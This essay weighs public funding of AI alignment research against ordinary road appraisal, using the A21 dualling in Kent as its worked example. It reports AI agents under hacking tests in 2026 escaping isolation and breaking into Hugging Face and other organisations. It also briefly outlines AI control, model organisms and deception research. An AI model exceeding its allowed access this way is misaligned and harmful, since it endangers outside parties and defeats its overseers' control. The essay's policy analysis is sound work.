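# Government investment in AI alignment: which projects suit public money, and how it differs from building roads

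## What alignment research is and why a government might pay for it

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Those companies and a few philanthropic foundations appear to have paid for most of the research so far. Governments started funding it more recently. The US National Science Foundation announced money for safety research in 2023, and the UK opened a fund specifically for alignment in July 2025. Officials spending public money on alignment research face the same questions as they would with a new road, namely what the country gets and whether the work would have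 happened anyway.

The problem arises because developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well against examples and human ratings. A model can score well and still have picked up tendencies that its developer never wanted and cannot find by inspecting those numbers.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI did not want them to hack anyone outside the test, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI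 model* (2026).

A chatbot that misquotes a tax rule is failing at its task, an ordinary product fault that a better product would fix. The agents at Hugging Face were, if anything, too good at their task. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. Capability research would not have helped, since a more capable agent would presumably have got into the servers faster.

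The boundaries are less clear than they look in that example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has made models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had gone through RLHF for helpfulness but not yet for harmlessness. When a tester played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field, naming them and giving reasons for each. The model was very obedient to its user, but it was nothing like what OpenAI meant to release. Guest and colleagues therefore define alignment by the developer's intentions, since in practice developers set the limits on what users can get.

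Alignment research has several branches. Theorists look for training methods and mathematical guarantees that would still hold when a person cannot check a system's work directly. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to explain or predict what it does, and their work might one day expose a model that is deceiving its overseers. Work on adversarial robustness aims to keep a system behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail, for instance with prompts written to get around its safeguards. Testers look for dangerous abilities and a tendency to use them. Some deliberately build models with a known flaw, called model organisms, to study how the flaw arises and whether anyone can detect it. Researchers in a related field, AI control, assume that a model may misbehave and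 try to limit and audit what it can do. All of this work uses shared computing time, software, and models whose internal workings outsiders can examine.

### Why companies may buy too little

Suppose an alignment project costs *C* and is worth *B* to society, and the company paying for it captures a share *s* of that benefit. The company gains only if *sB* > *C*, while society gains whenever *B* > *C*. The economic case for public money is essentially that *s* is small. If *C* were $10 million and *s* were 5 per cent, to use invented figures, every project worth between $10 million and $200 million to society would go unfunded, although each would repay its cost.

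One reason for a government to fund alignment research is that companies benefit from findings they didn't pay for. A published training method helps a rival as much as the laboratory that funded it, and the rival's use doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too little of them. For example, OpenAI did much of the early work on RLHF, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, was soon using it to make its own models refuse harmful requests. A company could keep its findings secret to get a larger share of the benefit, but the total benefit would be smaller, because other companies' models would stay as unsafe as before and the public would still be exposed to them.

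Harm also falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Guest and colleagues argue that developers may capture much of the value their systems create without bearing an equivalent part of any catastrophe, though they say they have not tried to measure the gap. For very large harms, it seems hard to dispute that a gap exists, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

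A government might also pay for work that nobody else will buy soon. DARPA, the American military's research agency, gives this as its reason for funding university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its *AI Forge* (2026) describes many of the most consequential problems for national security as underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications. Guest and colleagues add that customers and managers can see a model become more useful within days but can barely see a fall in the chance of a rare disaster, so effort drifts towards the improvements people can see.

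Competition makes all this worse. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models unsafe. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company reasoned that withholding its own models does little for safety while other companies release dangerous ones. This pressure does not rule out all delay. After its stock market debut that November, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though this is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause it had once promised.

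### Why companies may not need the help

AI companies have good commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, since a model that ignores them is a bad product and one that attacks people is a legal liability. The British government's own case for its alignment fund also suggests that alignment has commercial value. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the AI minister calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and presents alignment research as the remedy. If that is right, companies selling AI stand to gain a great deal from alignment and should be willing to pay for it.

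Some investors already fund work presented as alignment. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). It is unclear how much of that money pays for alignment research, because the company also has to fund building the superintelligence itself.

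A government grant may pay for work a company would have done anyway. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money, and it could be near zero for research that improves next year's product. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend that public funders favour work with a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. Their examples include detecting when a system behaves in a novel way, training systems not to seek more power than a task needs, and building model organisms. They concede that experts disagree about the ranking, and that the best opportunities may run out as funding grows.

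Alignment research can also make AI systems more capable. One group that increased how much text a model can process at once said interpretability research had inspired its work. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental advances add little, because so many people are already trying to build stronger models. They also warn of a "dangerous valley", where partial progress makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too risky for everyone else. Funding research does not prevent this unless someone also has the power to stop the release.

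The practical objection is that the research often needs a great deal of computing and access to frontier models, which companies own. Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager for AI Forge, concedes that work needing both massive scale and deep, mission-driven research is hard to do in a company or a university alone. Computing is the easier of the two to obtain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI computing at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. A government can rent computing from the rest, but it cannot study the inside of an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so some of the most valuable projects cannot go ahead without a company's cooperation, even if they are fully funded.

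Given these objections, the case for public funding is weak for alignment research in general, but still strong for work that reduces risks to outsiders without improving a product.

### Who pays now

Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center in Berlin, proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (March 2025). He estimated that the world spends at most $400 million a year on alignment. To reach that figure, he started from an estimate of at most $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, then added $100 million for the world's AI safety institutes and a generous margin of error.

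The $176 million estimate came from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who had set out his method in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). For foundations, he added up grants listed in databases. For companies, he multiplied a guess at the size of each safety team by a guessed median salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. This gave a total of $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on the accounts of two non-profits, and McAleese thought the result was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

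Fox's ceiling is now too low. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If it does, one foundation will have committed two and a half times what Fox allowed for the whole world. The older counts may have been low even for their own time. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate by McAleese that global spending on existential AI risk was a little over $100 million in 2024. That is well below the amount Coefficient alone reports for that year, though the two figures cover different things.

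The best source on philanthropy as a whole is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a table of thirteen funders kept by a grant-making platform. Its entries add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. The totals also differ from yearly spending because they include multi-year commitments. Coefficient's 2026 total, for example, includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is probably between $1 billion and $2 billion. Much of this goes to policy, training and tracking AI progress, and the share that goes to alignment research in the strict sense is unknown.

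How much companies spend is even less clear. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese assumed a cost of $600,000 per person for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. At that rate, 300 such people would cost $180 million a year, but salaries have changed since then and computing could cost far more than staff. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the laboratories' publications by title, which gives a share of papers but not their cost.

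Governments appear to be the smallest of the three funders, at least for alignment itself. The UK's fund totalled £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's figures, and the paper finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which suggests that its data has large gaps.

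Another argument for public money is that tax revenue is much less exposed to AI companies' valuations than private giving may be. TNW, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 on a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and staff. If that money arrives, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' valuations and could shrink if they fall.

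Spending on AI itself is far larger. The consultancy McKinsey estimates 2026 investment in AI infrastructure and model architectures at about $769 billion, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026). The estimate covers more than data centres, and McKinsey reached it by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. The philanthropic safety funding in Manifund's table totals about 0.24% of the $769 billion.

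### The incidents of 2026

Fox had argued for research money partly because the public was not paying attention, which left costlier policies with little chance. The public began to pay more attention in the second half of 2026. Nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins in August and September, also during tests of hacking skill. Then an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), describes members of Congress crowding into the kind of meeting that campaigners used to struggle to get. In polling he reproduces, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI still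 ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. In November's midterm elections, voters expressed a clearer view on data centres than on dangerous models. They backed restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026). The White House responded with an accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) summarises its four voluntary commitments, under which the companies monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, admit outside assessors and report to a board committee. None of these involves public money for research, and both the UK's alignment fund and AI Forge were under way before the Hugging Face attack.

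## A road scheme: how ordinary infrastructure spending is appraised

British officials use benefit-cost analysis to help decide which large roads to build. They estimate what a road will do for people, put a price on each effect, and divide the total by what the road costs. The A21 between Tonbridge and Pembury, in Kent, is a good example because the forecast that supported it and an evaluation from five years after it opened are both public. The new road roughly doubled speeds and made the route safer, but its estimated return is far below the forecast.

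Until 2017 this 2.5-mile stretch had one lane in each direction, between two sections that had two. It carried about 35,200 vehicles a day, 28 per cent above the level at which engineers expect congestion at peak times. Governments had considered improving it since 1986. A public inquiry backed a larger design in 1993, but a later government study judged a road on a new line too damaging to the environment. The Highways Agency, which then ran England's main roads, took a smaller scheme to a second inquiry in 2013. Stiles, the inspector in charge, set out the agency's case in *Report to the Secretaries of State* (2013).

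### How minutes become a benefit-cost ratio

The agency's analysts first modelled traffic with and without the new road, and counted only the difference as a benefit, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. They then multiplied the time saved by an official value of time, the sum that an hour of travel is worth to the traveller. This value varies with the mode, purpose and length of the trip, and today's values come from a national study of 2014 to 2015, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*. Under the department's guidance, analysts must also raise the values by 1.5 per cent a year in real terms, presumably because people with higher incomes will pay more to save time.

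For accidents, analysts use the value of preventing a fatality, the sum an official appraisal assigns to one statistical death avoided. If a safer junction cuts the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, it prevents one statistical death a year, though nobody can identify the person saved. TransportXtra's *2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, a letter to a trade magazine, gives a value of about £2 million for a fatal accident in 2018. The figure mostly reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves so, as the title suggests, preventing a death does not free £2 million in anyone's budget.

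A safety programme can look very good on this basis. Road Safety GB's *Safer Roads Fund will deliver £1.25bn social benefit* (2026) reports an estimate that this English fund will prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries over 20 years, with benefits of £1.25 billion at a cost of £195 million.

Most of a road's cost comes at the start, while its benefits arrive over decades. Analysts compare the two by discounting, which reduces future costs and benefits by a yearly rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate at 3.5 per cent above inflation. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* attributes 0.5 points of this to people's preference for having things sooner, 1 point to the risk of a catastrophe, and 2 points to the fact that people will probably be richer later and so need an extra pound less. The rate falls for projects that last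 more than 30 years.

If *B* and *C* are the benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is:

$$\text{BCR} = \frac{\sum_t B_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}$$

Suppose a bypass costs £90 million to build and £400,000 a year to maintain for 60 years. Each day 30,000 vehicles save four minutes each, a total of 2,000 hours a day or 730,000 hours a year. At an invented £10 an hour, that time is worth £7.3 million a year. The bypass also prevents one death every two years, which is worth £1 million a year if preventing a death is valued at £2 million. At a constant discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £1 a year for 60 years has a present value of about £24.95. The benefits come to about £207 million and the costs to £100 million, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 2.07.

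In its 2013 evidence, the Highways Agency treated a ratio of 2 as the threshold for "high" value for money, so this bypass just passes. If drivers save a fifth less time than forecast, the ratio drops to 1.7, and if construction also costs a fifth more, it drops to about 1.4. Raising the value of time by 1.5 per cent a year, however, lifts the original ratio to about 2.8. An assumption about how people will value an hour in the 2070s can therefore change the ratio more than a large error in the traffic forecast.

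The A21 appraisal followed the same steps in far more detail. The agency valued the savings in journey time and vehicle running costs at £286 million. It expected the road to prevent 15 deaths, 74 serious injuries and 179 slight ones over 60 years, which it valued at £29 million. After subtracting delays during construction and the cost of extra carbon emissions, it estimated benefits of about £291 million against costs of about £83 million, a ratio of 3.49. After ministers approved the scheme, the Highways Agency's *A21 Tonbridge to Pembury dualling gets the green light* promised a "fivefold return", with no calculation to explain the higher figure.

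The ratio leaves out anything without an agreed price. On the A21 this included nine hectares of ancient woodland and a listed farmhouse in the road's path. Appraisers describe such losses alongside the ratio. The standard form for presenting results, used in Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Appendix J Hicks Gate economic assessment tables*, includes a warning not to decide on the ratio alone. Officials seem to need this warning, since the Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios among the problems the Treasury is trying to fix.

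### Why this works for roads

The agency could attempt all this because a dual carriageway was a familiar thing to buy. Engineers already knew how to build one, so the main technical doubts were about the ground underneath. Analysts could also learn from many earlier roads, because the agency and its successor have evaluated major schemes after opening since 2002, according to National Highways' *POPE of major enhancements evaluation approach 2026* (2026).

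The people who benefit from a road are easy to count. Sensors count vehicles, navigation companies sell data on traffic speeds, and police record collisions that cause injuries. The benefits also start on the day the road opens, so an evaluator can compare the years before and after. An alignment project has few of these advantages.

### The A21 five years after opening

The road opened in September 2017. National Highways' *A21 Pembury to Tonbridge Dualling five-year post-opening project evaluation* compares 2014 with 2022. The average southbound journey time fell from 5 minutes 1 second to 2 minutes 23 seconds, and the northbound time from 3 minutes 42 seconds to 2 minutes 11 seconds. Construction cost 24 per cent more than forecast because workers found hazardous material in the ground at several places.

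National Highways then recalculated the road's value over 60 years, as far as its data allowed. It gave no new ratio, so the total and ratio in the right-hand column below come from adding up its figures.

| £ million, 2010 prices | Forecast | Estimate after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Journey-time savings | 286.9 | 123.3 |
| Safety | 29.1 | 29.1 (kept from forecast) |
| Delays during building and maintenance | −15 | −15 (kept from forecast) |
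| Carbon emissions | −13 | −13 (kept from forecast) |
| Fuel tax, less vehicle running costs | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Total benefits | 291 | 126 |
| Costs | 82.8 | 102.5 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.5 | 1.2 |

National Highways rates the road "low" value for money on these priced benefits alone, and "medium" once it allows for benefits it could not price. However, one paragraph of the evaluation gives "low" for both.

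The fall from 3.5 to 1.2 overstates how badly the road has done. National Highways had no journey-time data for 7pm to 7am, and it left out time savings on the surrounding roads, which the original forecast included. Traffic in the South East was also still 6 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, so fewer people were saving time. The new estimate carries that shortfall forward for the rest of the 60 years, so the road will be worth more than estimated if traffic recovers.

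According to National Highways' *A21 Tonbridge to Pembury dualling one-year post-opening project evaluation*, journey-time savings made up 99 per cent of the forecast benefit, but the appraisal documents did not record the journey times expected in the opening year. As a result, nobody can check whether the model got them wrong. Clark (2022), in *Benefits of A1 scheme unclear as forecasting proves inadequate*, reported that National Highways also could not measure the journey-time benefits of a scheme on the A1 in Yorkshire, because it lacked usable forecasts. Keeping the forecast figures would have avoided both failures.

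By contrast, the forecast of safety benefits was probably too low. The agency had expected the scheme to prevent 141 injury collisions in 60 years. Collisions on the new road fell from 27 a year to 4, while National Highways would have expected about 21 a year without the scheme. At that rate the road would prevent 141 collisions in less than nine years. National Highways still kept the original £29.1 million estimate of the safety benefit, because the appraisal had not separated the new road from the roads around it.

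Even the number of collisions before the scheme is uncertain. The five-year evaluation put it at 27 a year and the one-year evaluation at 15, possibly because they covered different stretches of road. The lower figure fits the 80 accidents in five and a half years that the agency reported at the inquiry. A fall from 15 to 4 a year would still be a large improvement, but only about half the reduction reported in the five-year evaluation.

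### How far forecasts miss

Roads are much easier to measure than to predict, and the A21 is not unusual. The best-known international evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) compared forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects and found that roads cost 20 per cent more than forecast on average. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005) examined 183 road projects and found that traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, in either direction, for half of them.

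Forecasts for small schemes are less accurate. The consultancy Atkins reviewed evaluations of 756 small English road improvements, each done at least a year after opening, as reported in TransportXtra's *Huge errors found in forecasts for small road improvements*. Costs came within 25 per cent of the forecast for 58 per cent of schemes, but journey-time benefits did so for only 23 per cent and accident benefits for 12 per cent. Chance can explain some of the error in the accident figures, because collisions on a short stretch of road are rare, but it is a less convincing explanation for the journey-time errors.

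More recent results for large schemes are also poor. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the regulator of England's main roads, looked at five-year evaluations of 11 smart motorways in its *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*. Smart motorways use electronic signs and sometimes the hard shoulder to carry more traffic. Eight of the 11 were not on track to deliver the value for money that planners had expected, and six had fallen short on journey times. ORR found the same tendency in eight evaluations of other kinds of scheme. The widening of the A14 at Kettering may end up as "poor" value if current trends continue, according to National Highways' *A14 Kettering Bypass junction 7 to 9, five-year post-opening evaluation*. However, that evaluation used a traffic count from 2021, so the pandemic could account for part of the poor result.

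Some forecasts do prove roughly accurate. On the M25 between junctions 16 and 23, journey-time benefits were forecast at £2,264 million and came to £2,042 million, according to figures a campaign group collected for Transport Action Network's *Smart motorway POPE findings Feb 2026* (2026).

The roads agency has drawn a much more favourable conclusion from its own evaluations. Highways England's *Evaluation Insight Paper* (2019) covers 85 of them and finds about £3 of benefit for every £1 spent. Six years earlier the agency had put the figure above £4, according to Highways Magazine's *Highways Agency publishes report major schemes*. Forecasts for individual roads could still have been bad, since a scheme forecast to return £5 for every £1 is still worth building if it returns £3. The averages are less useful for choosing between two schemes with forecast benefit-cost ratios of 2 and 2.5,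 because the error in either forecast is probably larger than the difference between them.

The averages also depend on a lot of forecasting. Evaluators observe a few years of traffic and extend the trend over the rest of the road's life. National Highways' *POPE methodology note 2024* (2024) says the agency now usually does this three years after a road opens, to judge benefits over 30 to 60 years. The A21's benefits after about 2022 are still a prediction, though better informed than the agency's 2013 forecast.

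Costs can overrun long before a scheme is first evaluated. CEPA (2026), an economics consultancy, reports that the estimate for a junction on the A46 near Coventry rose by 35 per cent before construction started, because detailed design work showed that the original option was undeliverable. ORR found that ten of the 11 main-road schemes under construction in March 2026 were over budget, although many of them only slightly. The government also spends money on schemes that it later cancels, and it wrote off £252 million when it cancelled two in June 2025.

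### Traffic that new roads create

Critics of road building argue that a wider road attracts new trips until it is congested again. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner found that driving in American cities rises roughly in proportion to the length of interstate lanes. If the same happened in Kent, the A21's time savings would shrink over the decades and its carbon emissions would grow.

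Defenders of new roads answer that the extra trips benefit the people who make them. Appraisers usually credit a new trip with half the saving of an existing one. The driver did not think the trip worthwhile at the old journey time, so the gain must lie between nothing and the full saving. This rule is reasonable, but appraisers still have to estimate how many new trips there will be.

Even after a road opens, it is hard to tell how much traffic it has added. On the A21, traffic rose by 19.1 per cent between 2014 and 2022, and National Highways had to estimate how much it would have risen without the new road. Traffic in the South East had fallen by 0.6 per cent, while traffic on the main A roads that National Highways runs had grown by 12 per cent. National Highways used the average of the two and attributed an increase of 12.6 per cent to the new road. The figure would have been about 6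 per cent if it had used only the A roads, and about 20 per cent if it had used only the region.

Some of this traffic had moved from the A26, a parallel road that became less busy. Other drivers seem to have changed when they travelled, since the northbound morning peak moved from 8am to 9am in the first year. Traffic counts do not show how many drivers were in either group and how many were making entirely new trips. Average speeds were still about 65 miles an hour in 2022, so the extra traffic had not yet used up the new capacity.

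## Putting an alignment project through the same appraisal

An official appraising the UK's £27 million alignment fund can work out the costs for the benefit-cost ratio as easily as for the A21, but the benefits are much harder to estimate. For the road, analysts could forecast the minutes saved, look up the value of a minute, and compare the forecast with real traffic a few years later. None of those steps works for alignment research, although several economists and philosophers have tried to estimate its benefits.

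### Where the road method fails

Alignment researchers produce papers, software and trained people, but there is no agreed way to measure how much any of these improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, proposes measuring safety knowledge by how far it lowers the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe, with each halving of that chance as the unit. In Gan's main example, the most advanced AI model would be 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows, so its developer needs about 5.8 halvings. If the developer devotes all its computing to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and meeting the limit takes about 17. However, Gan got the 2.9 months by fitting the paper's model to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is by this measure.

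Alignment funds are also too new to have a record of past projects like the one road planners use. Even a good record might not help much, because a method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones.

The benefit is also something that doesn't happen. Evaluators could see collisions fall on the A21 because crashes there had been common. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so everyone would expect another year without one whether the research worked, failed or was never needed. Officials could count smaller incidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face, but the count would depend heavily on how many agents companies run and how they test them. It is also unclear whether fewer small incidents would mean a lower chance of a very large one.

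Additionality is a further problem. Without public money, nobody would have widened the A21, but a company or foundation might well have paid for the same alignment research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that extra research money usually brings a discovery forward instead of creating it. If a field spends *R* pounds a year, one more pound brings the discovery forward by 1/*R* of a year. In a field that spends £1 billion a year, £27 million gains about ten days. This assumes that other funders carry on as before. A foundation that sees the government paying for theory might move its money elsewhere, shrinking the gain, or take the government's interest as a recommendation and give more.

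Evaluators can measure part of this by comparing researchers who won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) describes a study that made this comparison for American energy grants to small firms. Winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. A government should probably run the same comparison on an alignment fund, because it would show whether the losing applicants found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, though not whether the work made anyone safer.

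### A break-even calculation

One way round the missing benefit figure is to work out how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose the fund lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the UK. If Δ is the fall in that chance, *N* the population and *v* the value of preventing a fatality, the fund breaks even when Δ × *N* × *v* equals its cost *C*. With 69 million people and a value of £2.4 million each:

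$$\Delta = \frac{C}{N \times v} = \frac{£27\text{ million}}{69\text{ million} \times £2.4\text{ million}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

The fund's benefits equal its cost if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by about 1.6 in ten million. This values each prevented death at £2.4 million, which is roughly the 2018 figure of £2 million adjusted for inflation. Using £2 million instead would raise the required reduction only to 2 in ten million. In road appraisal terms, the fund has to prevent about 11 statistical deaths, fewer than the 15 that the Highways Agency expected the A21 to prevent.

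Each resident would be paying 39p for a tiny cut in their own risk of death, which is the kind of change officials designed the value of preventing a fatality to measure. Nobody would have to pay the full value of 69 million lives. At £2.4 million each, that comes to about £166 trillion, more than fifty times what the UK produces in a year.

Discounting makes little difference to the result. If the catastrophe would have come ten years from now, the Treasury's 3.5 per cent rate raises the break-even point to 2.3 in ten million. The rate is not well suited to this case, however, because 1 percentage point of it already accounts for the risk of a catastrophe, which the Treasury treats as fixed and the fund is meant to reduce.

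The main difficulty is estimating Δ, the amount by which the fund cuts the chance of catastrophe. Two assessors could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether the fund is worth the money. If an optimist thinks the cut will be 1 in 100,000, the benefit is £1.7 billion and the ratio is about 61. If a sceptic thinks it will be 1 in a billion, the benefit is about £166,000 and the ratio is 0.006, so almost all of the £27 million would be wasted. These estimates of Δ differ by a factor of 10,000, whereas the forecast for the A21 was too high by a factor of about three.

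Reasonable people could easily disagree by this much. The optimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and think the fund removes one part in 10,000 of it, while the sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and thinks the fund removes one part in a million. They differ a hundredfold on each number, so their estimates of how much the fund lowers the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of 10,000.

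Evidence cannot directly settle which assessor is right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without the fund were 1 per cent, and someone could rerun British history 100,000 times with the fund and 100,000 times without it. The optimist would expect about 1,000 catastrophes without the fund and 999 with it. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by several dozen, so even this experiment could not detect the fund's effect.

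The break-even point is low because the value of the lives at stake is so large, so an official who rejects the fund on value for money has to believe that its effect on the risk is extremely small. But supporters of almost any project with some story about preventing extinction could claim an effect of 1.6 in ten million, and the calculation doesn't help an official tell a good claim from a bad one or choose between two applicants.

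Δ must also be net of any harm the research does. Safety research can make AI systems more capable, as RLHF did, and more capable systems may bring the danger closer. Nobody can measure either the benefit or the harm, but suppose the fund's research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in ten million and also speeds up AI development enough to raise it by 2 in ten million. The net cut of 1 in ten million is below the break-even point. If the faster development raised the chance by 4 in ten million instead, the fund would have made the country less safe even though its researchers had done what they promised.

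Guest and colleagues thought such accidental speed-ups were probably small. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to check. In its model, a regulator decides how much computing power an AI developer must devote to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works. Not knowing does little harm unless the safety research also advances capability. That side effect changes how much each rule costs, so a regulator who ignores it may choose a rule the country cannot afford.

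### Valuing a smaller risk

Most academics who have tried to calculate the right level of spending start with the value of life, for which official figures are reasonably firm. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose work was partly inspired by Covid-19, estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

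Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who can spend income either on ordinary consumption or on lowering the chance of extinction. The person wants to enjoy life now but also to be alive later. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is around 180. If the risk is 1 per cent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

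For the full model, Jones needs to know how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. He assumes that money can remove only a fraction φ of the initial risk δ₀, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part. After total spending equal to *g* years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

$$\delta(g) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi(1-\xi)^g\right]$$

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of those years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then ran ten million simulations with other values. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. These results don't depend on future generations, whom Jones leaves out of the baseline.

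The baseline answer seems too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. At the GDP per person he uses, about $85,000, spending 15.8 per cent for ten years costs each American about $134,000. He values removing a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000, so removing all of the removable half would be worth $50,000. The spending would remove two-thirds of that half, a benefit worth about $33,000. The cause appears to be a confusion of units in this March 2025 draft, which counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

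Correcting this changes the conclusion. At the baseline, the first dollar spent would buy roughly 40 cents of benefit, so it would be best to spend nothing. If the risk were 5 per cent, the lower of two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar would buy about $2 of benefit. The averages from the simulations come from the same formula, so they are presumably too high as well. Jones still claims in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

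Jones's calculation would have a problem even without the error, because he has evidence for the value of life but none for φ or ξ. In the simulations, he therefore treats almost all their possible values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He calculates that if the spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would fall to zero. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

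Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at an even larger sum. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even using risk estimates as low as those of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and they call current underinvestment colossal. However, they compare a risky future with one in which the spending guarantees a good outcome, which no research fund can do. Their figure is therefore the most that complete safety could be worth.

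*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, applies the ordinary appraisal methods of American agencies to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose it cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.6.

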